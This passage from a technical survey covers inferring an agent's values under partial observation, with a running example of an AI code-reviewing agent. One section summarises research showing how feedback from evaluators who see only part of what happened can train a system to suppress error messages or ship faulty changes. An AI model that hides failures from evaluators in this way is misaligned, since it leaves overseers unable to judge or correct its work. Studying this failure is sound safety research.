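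By this measure, the method succeeded in four of the five problems when given the complete policy. The exception was Rock Sample, in which a rover must decide which rocks to collect using a noisy long-range sensor. The inferred reward function made the observed policy optimal, but it also made another policy optimal that was worth 13.42 less than the observed one under the true rewards. Choi and Kim suspect that their rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions caused this failure.

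The observer uses a different procedure for records of behaviour. The observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "sampled a good rock" or "left the map on the wrong side", and guesses the weights. A planning program computes the best policy for these weights. The observer compares this policy with the record, adjusts the weights so that the recorded behaviour earns more reward than every policy found so far, and repeats these steps. Choi and Kim tried three versions. One compares total values, while the other two compare how much of each feature the policies collect and differ in how they adjust the weights. The table gives the results for Rock Sample, where the demonstrator's policy is worth 21.11.

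| Features supplied | Comparing values | Comparing features, by optimisation | Comparing features, by projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, matching the true rewards | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
| 17, some redundant | 20.83 | 20.62 | 20.16 |
| 1,024, one per state and action | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

With the right 11 features, all three versions nearly matched the demonstrator. With 1,024 features, which build in almost no assumptions about the rover's goals, the version that compares values did very badly. Choi and Kim explain that very different weights can produce almost equal values, so equal values are poor evidence that the weights are right. The other versions held up better, but the comparison still shows how much the 11 features contributed, and whoever chose them already knew what kinds of goals the rover might have.

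Rawat and Rust relay the objection that choosing by margins requires the demonstrated behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin under a single reward function. Real demonstrators make mistakes, and such a method has no good way to treat an action as a mistake. Other work has kept the linear conditions and applied them to other problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) generalises Ng and Russell's version of them to stopping problems, in which an agent decides when it has seen enough evidence.

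### Planning is the bottleneck

In the runs that used records, Choi and Kim's program spent on average 79% of its time solving POMDPs. It has to compute a new plan for each guess at the reward function, because the observer can't tell whether a guess explains the behaviour without knowing what an agent with those values would do. With 1,024 features, the value-comparing version took more than eight hours on a problem with 129 states.

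If an agent sees the full state, its policy needs only one action per state, so a small environment has finitely many such policies. But an agent that sees only part of the state has to act on its beliefs about it, and those beliefs form a continuous space, with an action needed at every point. Its best policy may even require unlimited memory of past observations. Estimating the agent's values is therefore at least as hard as planning, and the observer has to plan many times.

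Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, try to make planning cheaper and to get by with fewer demonstrations. They replace the margin with causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable an agent's actions are given what has happened so far:

H = Σₜ γᵗ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

Many policies would earn the same total reward as the demonstrations. Among these, the method looks for the one with the highest causal entropy, meaning the policy that is as random as possible while still matching the demonstrations. "Causal" means that each action may depend on past events but not future ones. Ordinary entropy also takes future events into account, which makes the optimisation harder when outcomes are random.

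The calculation alternates between two steps. With the reward weights fixed, it finds the policy that maximises causal entropy plus expected reward. It then lowers the weight of anything this policy produces more of than the demonstrations did. It scores the demonstrations by the agent's beliefs, so a change that the reviewing agent shipped after a pass counts as 1/13 of a faulty change. If the demonstrations come to 6 shipped faults per 100 reviews and the current policy would ship 8, the next round penalises faults more heavily.

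For an agent that sees the state, the first step is an optimization problem with a single peak, which standard methods can find. An agent that sees only part of the state must behave the same way in all states that look the same to it. This constraint involves the product of two unknowns, how often the agent visits each state and how it acts there, which creates many separate peaks. Djeumou and colleagues solve a linear approximation of the problem near the current policy, then check the new policy against the original problem. If the new policy is better, they keep it and try a larger step next time. Otherwise, they return to the previous policy and try a smaller step. The procedure finds a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

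On small problems the new method has no advantage. In a maze with 17 states, an established planner called SARSOP found a policy worth 47.83 in a quarter of a second, while the new method reached 46.32 in two seconds, and only when given ten memory states. Its advantage appears on larger problems. When Djeumou and colleagues made movement slippery in a pursuit game with 1,321 states, SARSOP's time rose from 14 to 81 seconds, while the new method's rose from 10 to 13. In the largest game, with 36,361 states, SARSOP produced nothing within an hour, while the new method found a good policy.

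### Telling the method about the task

Djeumou and colleagues also let the observer state part of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the maze experiments, the statement was that the agent never enters a bad state, and the method had to find a policy that made this true with probability at least 0.9.

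The task statement helped most when the demonstrator could see more than the learner. In one condition, the demonstrator saw the whole maze, while the learner saw only the walls next to it. A learner with no memory and no task statement earned 57% less in this condition than when the demonstrator's view was also limited. Memory reduced the loss to 18%, and the task statement almost removed it. In a harder game, where the agent must reach an exit without being detected by two patrolling players, the method learned nothing useful without the statement "avoid detection until you reach the exit".

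The largest test, with 3,350 states and 944 possible observations, used a simulated ground vehicle in a village. The vehicle saw only four grid cells around it and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. A person drove it to a destination ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel but often crossing gravel anyway. Trained on these ten drives alone, the vehicle failed to avoid gravel. It avoided gravel when the method also used the statement "no gravel until the goal", again with probability at least 0.9.

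This result is useful to someone who wants a well-behaved vehicle, but it is weaker evidence about inferring values, because the researchers supplied the driver's dislike of gravel, which the drives had not revealed. An observer who doesn't know what an AI system wants cannot add such a statement. If the observer of the reviewing agent wrote in "never ships after two failed tests", the inferred values would be cautious partly because of that addition.

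Like Choi and Kim, Djeumou and colleagues separate the agent's beliefs from its values by giving the method the true transition and observation probabilities. They list this as a limitation.

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study a case where part of the reward is hidden from the observer. A reward machine is a reward function with a memory, such as one that rewards shipping a change only if the tests passed earlier and a colleague then approved it. The observer sees how the agent acts after each sequence of events but doesn't see the machine's memory. They prove that the observer needs only sequences up to a finite length, which depends on the number of states in the environment and an upper limit on the machine's size. Their algorithm then recovers the machine exactly, except for differences that don't affect the policy.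 The agent can see the state of its environment, so the paper doesn't deal with false beliefs about the state.

### When the agent may be wrong about its environment

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) drops the assumption that the agent knows the true probabilities. The agent knows the structure of its task but may be wrong about the probabilities, and it acts optimally for the POMDP it believes it faces. The reviewing agent, for example, would know that changes are good or faulty and that tests sometimes miss faults, but it might misjudge how often tests miss them.

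The unknown numbers include the agent's rewards and costs and its assumptions about the environment. Wu and colleagues put them in one list, θ, and look for the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. They have the agent's observations and actions, but they treat its beliefs as hidden because they allow those beliefs to drift a little at random. The expectation-maximisation algorithm suits problems with hidden quantities of this kind.

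1. Guess θ.
2. Using that θ, compute how probable each sequence of beliefs is, given what the agent saw and did.
3. Adjust θ to make the actions and belief changes more probable, averaged over those sequences. Each adjustment requires solving the agent's POMDP again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until θ settles.

Each round raises the probability of the observed actions, though the process can stop at a local peak. Wu and colleagues also assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a little noise. A perfect maximiser's choices jump from one action to another as θ changes, so the algorithm would have no slope to follow.

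The test of the method used a simulated animal that forages from two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random. A box's colour hints at whether it holds food, but the animal has to press a button to find out. The animal gains 1 for food and 0.2 for resting in the middle, and loses 0.3 for each press and 0.2 for each step between locations. It has wrong beliefs about the boxes, as the table shows.

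| Chance per time step | True value | Animal's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The animal also thought the colours were more informative than they were. The method approximately recovered the animal's assumptions and costs from 5,000 time steps, and its estimates of the animal's moment-to-moment beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limited data. They then simulated a second animal with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the first, spent about as much time at each location and waited about as long between presses.

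The errors are informative. Wu and colleagues describe higher rates of food appearing and lower rates of it disappearing, which a higher cost of pressing the button makes up for. One can show why such errors are hard to avoid. Once the animal has opened a box and taken any food, it knows the box is empty. If it assumes that food appears with probability g and disappears with probability e at each step, its belief that there is food t steps later is

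g/(g + e) × [1 − (1 − g − e)ᵗ],

as long as it ignores the colours. For box 1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.1. Now change them to 0.25 and 0.05. Their sum is the same, so the belief is exactly 25% higher at every moment. Make the same 25% change for box 2, and raise all the costs, the value of resting and the noise by 25% as well. After it has opened both boxes, this more hopeful and more effort-averse animal behaves just like the original.

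Only the colours distinguish the two animals, because evidence multiplies odds, not probabilities. Suppose a box shows a colour that is twice as likely when the box holds food. A 40% belief that it holds food becomes 57%, and a 50% belief becomes 67%. The second belief was 25% higher than the first and is now only 17% higher, so the two animals will sometimes act differently. These differences are small because the colours are ambiguous, so measuring them takes a lot of data.

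Inverse rational control therefore breaks the tie by assuming that the agent's world model has a known form with a few adjustable numbers, that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and that food is worth the same in either box. The observer must also know which colours the agent saw. Wu and colleagues built their simulated animal to meet all these conditions, so the experiment shows that the method works when they hold. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* extends the method to environments that vary continuously.

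For the reviewing agent, an assumption of this kind can let the observer distinguish the two reviewers with identical records, one with a ratio L/B of 2 and an accurate view of the tests, the other with a ratio of 20 and too much faith in them. If both know that one change in five is faulty, the observer can simply show them a change with no test results. The odds that it is good are 4 to 1, so the first reviewer ships it and the second holds it. But if the observer can't assume that they agree about how common faults are, this test fails too, because a reviewer with a low ratio who believes faults are common enough would also hold the change.

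### How people make the same inference

Wu and colleagues see their method as closest to Bayesian theory of mind, a line of psychology research that models how people attribute beliefs and desires to one another. Its best-known experiment appears in *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017). Viewers watch a hungry student look for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. The student can see a Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers tend to conclude that he likes Mexican food best and was hoping to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears.

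The model infers this by inverting a POMDP planner. It computes how a student would walk under many combinations of preferences and starting beliefs, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the observed path. Its inferences closely matched viewers' average ratings. A version that assumed the student knew where every truck was matched them less well, because a student who already knew would have had no reason to look.

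Here the observer knows what the student can see from each spot and that the student prefers to walk less. The model also assumes that the student likes a truck equally well wherever it is parked, which is the kind of state-independence that Savage needed. These assumptions are reasonable for a choice of lunch. But the experiment tests only whether the model's inferences match people's, and both may be wrong in the same way.

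Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman added weakness of will in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their agents also choose where to eat. They may not know which places are open, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward u after a delay d counts as u/(1 + kd). Their preferences can then reverse as a temptation gets closer. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut worth 6 is three steps away, and a healthy meal worth 15 is six steps away. At the start, the doughnut counts as 1.5 and the meal as 2.1, so the agent sets out for the meal. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the meal as 3.75, so the agent chooses the doughnut instead.

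An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts, and would struggle to explain why a more self-aware agent takes a long detour to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues assign prior probabilities to the agent's preferences, its knowledge and its kind of discounting, and update all of them together on the routes it takes. Their results were similar to the explanations that people gave for the same routes. The observer can distinguish the agent's preferences from its failings because the observer has specified a short list of possible failings in advance.

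### Fixing the values and inferring the bias

An observer can also state what the agent ought to value and then estimate how its behaviour departs from that, as in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021). The paper describes an agent by three numbers: how flexibly it adjusts its actions to their value, how optimistic or pessimistic its picture of the environment is, and how readily it changes its beliefs given new evidence.

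Jarrett and colleagues simulated a doctor who decides whether a patient has a disease. Each test is right 70% of the time and subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward. A correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. The chance of disease is 84% after two positive tests and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for the third, but two other simulated doctors stop after the second. One is too optimistic and overreacts to the tests. The other reads the tests correctly but is reluctant to keep changing its beliefs, so it settles for less evidence.

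They then applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the doctors are unbiased, to both records. It estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the reward for a right one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. The true ratio was 3.6 for both. The method therefore underestimated how much the doctors cared about errors, and its estimates did not distinguish between them. Jarrett and colleagues' own method, which was given the correct values, identified each doctor's bias.

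Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors choose whether to order a brain scan. They fixed the cost of a scan at 1 and the benefit of reaching 90% certainty at 2.5. Higher values of the method's optimism parameter mean less optimism. The estimate was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They interpreted this as doctors being less optimistic about patients at higher risk, which agrees with medical knowledge.

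This reading depends on the fixed values. If doctors care more about catching dementia in patients over 75, they will order scans as though they were pessimistic about those patients, and a method that holds values constant will attribute the difference to the doctors' beliefs. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters give an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and don't claim to describe what doctors actually think. The approach suits an auditor who wants to measure how far an agent departs from a given standard. If an AI system's values are themselves in question, the auditor would learn what the system would have to believe for its behaviour to meet the standard, but would need other evidence of whether it believes that.

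## Remaining ambiguity and the cost of assuming the wrong world model

Even if the observer knows the agent's world model and everything the agent has seen, many reward functions will still fit the agent's behaviour. The differences between them often don't matter in the environment where the observer recorded that behaviour, but they can matter a great deal in another environment, or if the observer was wrong about the world model.

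### Reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged

Suppose changes now reach the reviewing agent untested. It can ship a change immediately for a reward of 4, or run the tests at a penalty of 1 and then ship the change for a reward of 10. It discounts later rewards by γ = 0.9 per step. Testing first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent runs the tests.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, R′ = cR. As with B and L, this does not change a perfect maximiser's decisions. A Boltzmann-rational agent would choose the better action more consistently if its rewards doubled, so an observer could detect the doubling from its behaviour unless the noise σ might have doubled too.

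Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and sets

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In effect, the agent receives extra reward when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Let Φ be 5 for a tested change and 0 otherwise.

| | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | −1 | 3.5 |
| Ship a tested change | 10 | 5 |
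| Ship an untested change | 4 | 4 |
| Total for testing, then shipping | 8 | 8 |

An agent with the original rewards dislikes testing and does it only to get a better release, while an agent with the shaped rewards likes testing in itself. The two agents behave identically, so the observer can't tell whether testing is an end or a means.

The last kind of change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same:

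Σ T(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), summing over s′.

Suppose one untested change in five is faulty, and the reward of 4 for shipping one is an average of 6 if it works and −4 if it breaks. Adding any amount x to the reward for a working change and subtracting 4x from the reward for a breakage leaves the average at 4. An agent that gets 7 and −8 therefore behaves the same way, and so does one that gets 3 when the change works and 8 when it breaks. Unlike the other two transformations, this one depends on the transition law, because the adjustments cancel only if exactly one change in five is faulty. An observer who could assume that a breakage is equally bad in all circumstances could separate the two rewards by watching decisions at different fault rates.

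Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three transformations turns one into the other. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with known noise, the only remaining ambiguity comes from shaping and redistribution. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same, because every candidate ranks policies in the same order as the true reward function.

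If the system is a perfect maximiser, its choices are consistent with more reward functions. For example, its behaviour also fits Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing exactly what it does. The observed policy is optimal under every candidate reward function, but how bad the alternatives are may vary between candidates.

### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust show the size of the problem by counting. The choice frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational agent reveal only differences between the values of actions in the same state:

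σ log[π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

With |S| states and |A| actions, that makes |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. Against these, Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, covering the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about transitions. For ten states and three actions, the observer has 20 numbers from which to infer 321. (A stricter count, which includes every reward and allows for probabilities summing to one, gives 301.)

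If the observer already knows the agent's beliefs and discount factor, only the 30 rewards are unknown, and the data fall short by ten, or one per state. Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the solutions. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward function

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy, and v(s) is how much an agent with those rewards values being in state s. The policy itself places no restriction on v.

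To get a single answer, the observer has to add a normalisation, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Economists often assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, which assumed that a reader who stops gets nothing further from the story. But they call fixing the anchor reward this way "far from innocuous" in general, because if the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly while the inferred rewards are wrong.

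Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward to represent the whole class of rewards that fit. Taken literally, it describes an agent that values each action for its own sake and never plans ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such an agent.

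### How a perfect fit gives wrong predictions

Suppose the observer adopts the shaped rewards in the table, recorded as one number for each state and action, which fit the record perfectly. Then the test server breaks, so running the tests leaves a change untested. The real agent would ship at once, because testing would now reduce its reward by 1 and achieve nothing. In the observer's model, the agent receives a reward of 3.5 each time it runs the tests, for a discounted total of 3.5/(1 − 0.9) = 35 if it runs them forever, so the observer predicts that the agent will never ship anything.

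The 3.5 includes a shaping bonus of 4.5 for reaching the tested state, which the agent no longer reaches. If the observer had also recorded rewards by outcome, the agent would no longer receive that bonus. Shaping rewards that depend on the outcome preserves the best policy under any transition law, but not necessarily if the discount rate changes. If γ fell to 0.4, testing first would be worth 3 under the original rewards, so the agent would ship at once. Under the shaped rewards, testing first would be worth 5.5, so the agent would test first.

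Rawat and Rust report an experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely when trained with a method whose inferred reward absorbs the dynamics of the training environment. It learned to crawl when trained with a method that estimates the reward and the shaping term separately. The second method has a guarantee only if the environment is deterministic and rewards depend on the state alone, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a reviewer that likes or dislikes the act of testing.

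Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of counterfactual predictions are determined even when the rewards are not. One such class is easy to derive for a Boltzmann-rational agent with known noise. Suppose the environment stays the same and the observer changes some reward by a known amount, such as by imposing a fine of 3 for shipping untested changes. The fine reduces the 4 to 1 in both columns of the table and leaves the other entries unchanged. Since every candidate changes by the same amount, they all still predict the same behaviour as one another.

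A percentage change doesn't have this property. If the reward for shipping a tested change falls by 60%, it drops from 10 to 4 in the first column and from 5 to 2 in the second. Testing first is then worth 2.6 under the original rewards, which is less than shipping at once, but 5.3 under the shaped ones. Predictions also aren't safe in general when the results of actions change, as the broken server shows. A record of an AI system in one environment can therefore support predictions about new fines and bonuses, but usually not about new tools or permissions.

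### Watching the agent in two environments

If the observer can watch the agent under two discount rates or two transition laws, much of the ambiguity may disappear. Cao and colleagues prove that when the two environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both sets of choices, up to an added constant. Each environment yields its own family of candidates, one for each function v, and the true reward must belong to both families. That gives |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. The environments differ enough if the equation

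w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

holds only when at least one of w and w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment.

Suppose the reviewer that can test before shipping is Boltzmann-rational with σ = 1, and that nothing has any value to it after a change ships. With γ at 0.9, testing first is worth 4 more than shipping at once, and the reviewer tests 98% of the time. With γ at 0.4, testing first is worth 1 less, and it tests 27% of the time. Lowering γ by 0.5 reduces the advantage of testing by 5, so shipping a tested change must be worth 10. This rules out the shaped rewards, under which the reviewer would still test 82% of the time with γ at 0.4.

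The two environments don't quite meet the condition, though. The observer can work out that the reward for running the tests is 5 lower than the reward for shipping an untested change, but both rewards could be higher by the same amount. The agent is in the untested state only once, so it would get the extra amount whatever it did.

The environments must also differ enough for the difference to show in the data. If their discount factors were 0.9 and 0.88, the advantage of testing would differ by only 0.2 between them, and an error of 0.1 in measuring that difference would put the estimated reward for shipping a tested change off by 5. Cao and colleagues warn that this kind of sensitivity often matters in practice.

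*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies the same problem for perfect maximisers. According to Cao and colleagues, it shows that several well-chosen environments are enough to determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to scaling and shifting. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that the inferred reward transfers to new environments, even when the observer can't fully identify it, if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

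All this requires that the agent have the same reward function in every environment, and that the observer know what the agent believes about each one. An agent that hadn't noticed the test server was broken would go on testing, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it liked testing.

### What partial observation adds

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an ambiguity caused by partial observation in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, and developers train the system on a reward function inferred from the comparisons. The values to be inferred here are those of the human evaluator, who may not see everything the system did.

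If evaluators see everything and are Boltzmann-rational, their comparisons determine the return (total discounted reward) of each sequence of states, up to a constant. If they see only part of a sequence, they judge it by the return they expect, given what they saw and their beliefs about what happened. One can write these beliefs as a matrix M, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible sequence of states. The comparisons then depend on G, the vector of returns, only through the product MG. They therefore stay the same if we add to G any vector that M maps to zero. These vectors form the null space of M.

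Suppose an evaluator judges shipped changes by their test reports and compares those changes with a held change, which counts as 0. As at the start, one change in five is faulty, and good changes pass 90% of the time while faulty ones pass 30%.

| Evaluator sees | Belief that it is good | Belief that it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 12/13 | 1/13 |
| Fail | 4/11 | 7/11 |

If a good change is worth 1 to the evaluator and a faulty one −2, a pass is worth 10/13 on average and a fail −10/11. These values give two equations with one solution, so the observer recovers 1 and −2. But if the tests are worthless, both rows of the matrix become 0.8 and 0.2, the chances that a change is good or faulty before any test. The observer then learns from the comparisons only that the average is 0.4, which also fits an evaluator who values a good change at −1 and a faulty one at 6. The difference between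 the two lists of returns, (−2, 8), lies in the matrix's null space. Developers who happened to choose the second list would train a system to ship faulty changes on purpose, if it could recognise them.

Some of the null space may also be impossible because returns must be sums of rewards for individual states, and not every list of returns can arise this way. Lang and colleagues therefore define the ambiguity as the part of the null space that some reward function could produce. In one of their examples, the null space is not empty, but this restriction removes all of it, so the feedback determines the returns.

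In another example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. When the installation succeeds, the evaluator sees the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's comparisons depend only on the average return of the two cases, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. A reward function can give success with suppressed errors an arbitrarily high value and still fit the feedback, as long as this average stays the same. A system trained on such a reward function can learn to hide errors even if the developers modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly, and in general the system's regret can be arbitrarily high.

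Lang and colleagues tested four simulated settings based on these two examples. Standard training, which ignores the evaluator's limited view, never found the best policy. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three settings. In one of those three, the theory predicted remaining ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

This ambiguity differs from potential shaping, which in this setting changes returns only by a constant and so never changes the best policy. The null space reflects a real lack of information about what the evaluator wants.

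Their other main result is that, if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs produces only a small error in the inferred returns. The error in the returns is at most the size of the belief error, times the size of the true returns, times a factor that grows as M gets closer to having a null space. For example, suppose the observer thinks the evaluator's belief in a fault after a pass is 10%, when it is really 1/13, or 7.7%. The observer infers returns of 1.08 and −2.05, so the estimated ratio L/B is 1.9 instead of 2. If the tests are almost worthless, M is close to having a null space. Suppose the evaluator's belief in a fault is 19% after a pass and 21% after a fail, and the observer takes the first figure to be 20%. The estimated ratio is then 2.7, even though the error in the beliefs is smaller.

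### Assuming the wrong model

Skalse and Abate ask the corresponding question about inverse reinforcement learning. They count the transition law and the discount rate as part of the behavioural model, which links rewards to policies. The observer assumes a model f, but the agent follows a different model g. If the agent's reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model f is robust to this mistake if it meets two main conditions.

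- Every R′ the observer might infer is equivalent to R.
- f can account for any policy that g might produce.

They also require that f would give an equivalent answer if it were correct. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

Some mistakes are harmless. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and gets only the noise level wrong will still infer the right ranking of policies. If only the best policy matters, the agent doesn't have to be Boltzmann-rational, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. However, the assumption that the agent is a perfect maximiser isn't robust to any mistake.

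Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes the wrong transition law has no guarantee of inferring a reward function with the right optimal policies, however small the error and even if it affects only one state. This holds for every behavioural model that responds to rewards only through their expected values, which includes all the standard ones. It also holds for a wrong discount rate in any environment where actions affect what happens next, provided that reward shaping doesn't change the policies the behavioural model produces.

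A nearly correct world model can still give the wrong values, because rewards can be redistributed between outcomes without changing the expected value under that model. For the agent that gets 6 when an untested change works and −4 when it breaks, adding 100 to the first reward and subtracting 400 from the second leaves the expected value of shipping at 4 if the fault rate is 20%. At 21%, shipping is worth 3.9 under the original rewards and −1.1 under the new ones, so an agent with the original rewards would ship the change and one with the new rewards would hold it. With larger adjustments in the same ratio, an even smaller difference in the fault rate would have the same effect.

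This doesn't contradict Lang and colleagues' robustness result, which applies only when no ambiguity remains. In Skalse and Abate's setting, the rewards for an action's outcomes can differ from state to state, and behaviour constrains only their average, so reward can always be shifted between outcomes without changing that average.

The negative result concerns the worst case, which comes from candidates whose rewards for single outcomes are enormous compared with the averages they produce. An observer with grounds to limit this ratio could bound the damage from a small error in the transition law, but the limit would be another assumption about the agent's values. Without such a limit, an observer who treats a nearly grounded AI system as grounded can't be sure that the inferred values are nearly right.

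Assuming the wrong form of discounting can also lead an observer to infer the wrong values. Hyperbolic discounters, like the diner tempted by the doughnut, can abandon their own plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who joins a gym intending to exercise, then goes home on arrival. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that this person values paying for the membership itself.

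The paper defines three versions of Boltzmann rationality for agents with non-exponential discounting, since an agent whose preferences reverse over time can handle the reversals in more than one way. It proves that, in general, an observer who knows how the agent discounts and which version describes it still can't learn enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited data.

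### What carries over to POMDPs

Except for Lang and colleagues' results, the theorems in this section assume that both the agent and the observer see the full state. Researchers list extending these theorems to POMDPs as an open problem, and nobody appears to have published a complete extension.

If the process runs forever or ends in a state where Φ is zero, the shaping terms along any sequence of states add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total doesn't depend on what the agent does or sees, so shaping doesn't change the best policy in a POMDP either.

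An observer can also treat the agent's beliefs as states, as planning algorithms do. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the results of Cao and colleagues from finite sets of states to much more general spaces, which can include the continuous space of beliefs. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational over its beliefs, its theorem implies that the observer can determine the agent's rewards up to shaping by a function of the belief and arbitrary changes in situations that never arise.

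That set is larger than it needs to be, because the theorem allows any reward that depends on the belief, while an agent that cares about states must value a belief at the average of its values for the possible states. It is unclear how far this constraint narrows the set in general. It helps only if the agent's beliefs vary enough. For example, a reviewer with useful tests makes decisions at two different beliefs, but if the tests are worthless, the reviewer always decides at the same belief and the observer again learns only an average. If the observer calculates those beliefs from the wrong world model, the resulting set of values may not include the agent's real ones.

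## Bounding values when the observer cannot see what the agent saw

To calculate the beliefs behind a choice, an observer needs to know what the agent observed, but often nobody recorded it. For example, a company may know which changes its reviewing agent shipped and which it held, and later find out which were faulty, without having the test reports or anything else the agent read. Knowing the agent's decisions and which changes were faulty still limits what the agent's values can be.

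### An inequality that holds whatever the agent saw

Suppose the agent sees x and takes action a. If it maximises expected utility, no other action b would have been better given x:

Σₛ p(s) p(x | s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0.

The observer can't check this without x. But the inequality holds for every x that leads the agent to take a, so it still holds if we add up all these cases, weighting each by the probability π(a | x) that the agent takes a after seeing x. In each state, the sum of p(x | s) π(a | x) over all x is P(a | s), which is how often the agent takes a in that state. The result is

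Σₛ p(s) P(a | s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

for each action a that the agent takes and each alternative b. The observations have dropped out, and everything that remains is in the record except u.

The inequality means that the agent could not gain by replacing every choice of a with b. Economists call this condition "no improving action switches". Caplin and Martin (2015) show in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* that it is the only restriction that observed choices place on the values of a Bayesian agent whose information is hidden. This is because any values that satisfy the inequality would produce the recorded behaviour in an agent that saw only the message "ship" or "hold", sent with the right frequencies.

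Each inequality is linear in u, so if two utility functions satisfy all of them, any weighted average does too. The possible utility functions therefore form a convex set, which linear programming can search without solving a POMDP. As before, the set includes the zero function.

### The reviewer's interval

Suppose half of all changes are faulty, and the agent ships 90% of the good ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Holding is worth 0. Since the agent would not gain by holding everything it now ships,

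0.5 × 0.9 × B − 0.5 × 0.3 × L ≥ 0, so L/B is at most 3.

Since it would not gain by shipping everything it now holds,

0.5 × 0.7 × L − 0.5 × 0.1 × B ≥ 0, so L/B is at least 1/7.

No utility function with a negative B or L satisfies both conditions, so unless the utility function is zero, the observer also learns that the agent wants to ship good changes and avoid shipping faulty ones. If holding a good change has its own value, B is the difference between the value of shipping it and the value of holding it, and L is the corresponding difference for a faulty change.

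An observer who assumed that the agent could see faults would learn nothing useful about its values from this record. A perfect maximiser that sees the state and ships some good changes but holds others must be indifferent between shipping and holding them, so B is 0, and by the same reasoning L is 0.

Hidden information can also explain choices that look inconsistent. In an early draft of their paper, Caplin and Martin (2011) describe someone choosing between two products, A and B, on a display where either is equally likely to be on the left. The person picks A 90% of the time when it is on the left but only 30% of the time when it is on the right, which looks like a reversal of preference. They may still prefer A and see the display badly, since A makes up 56% of their left-hand choices and 75% of their right-hand choices.

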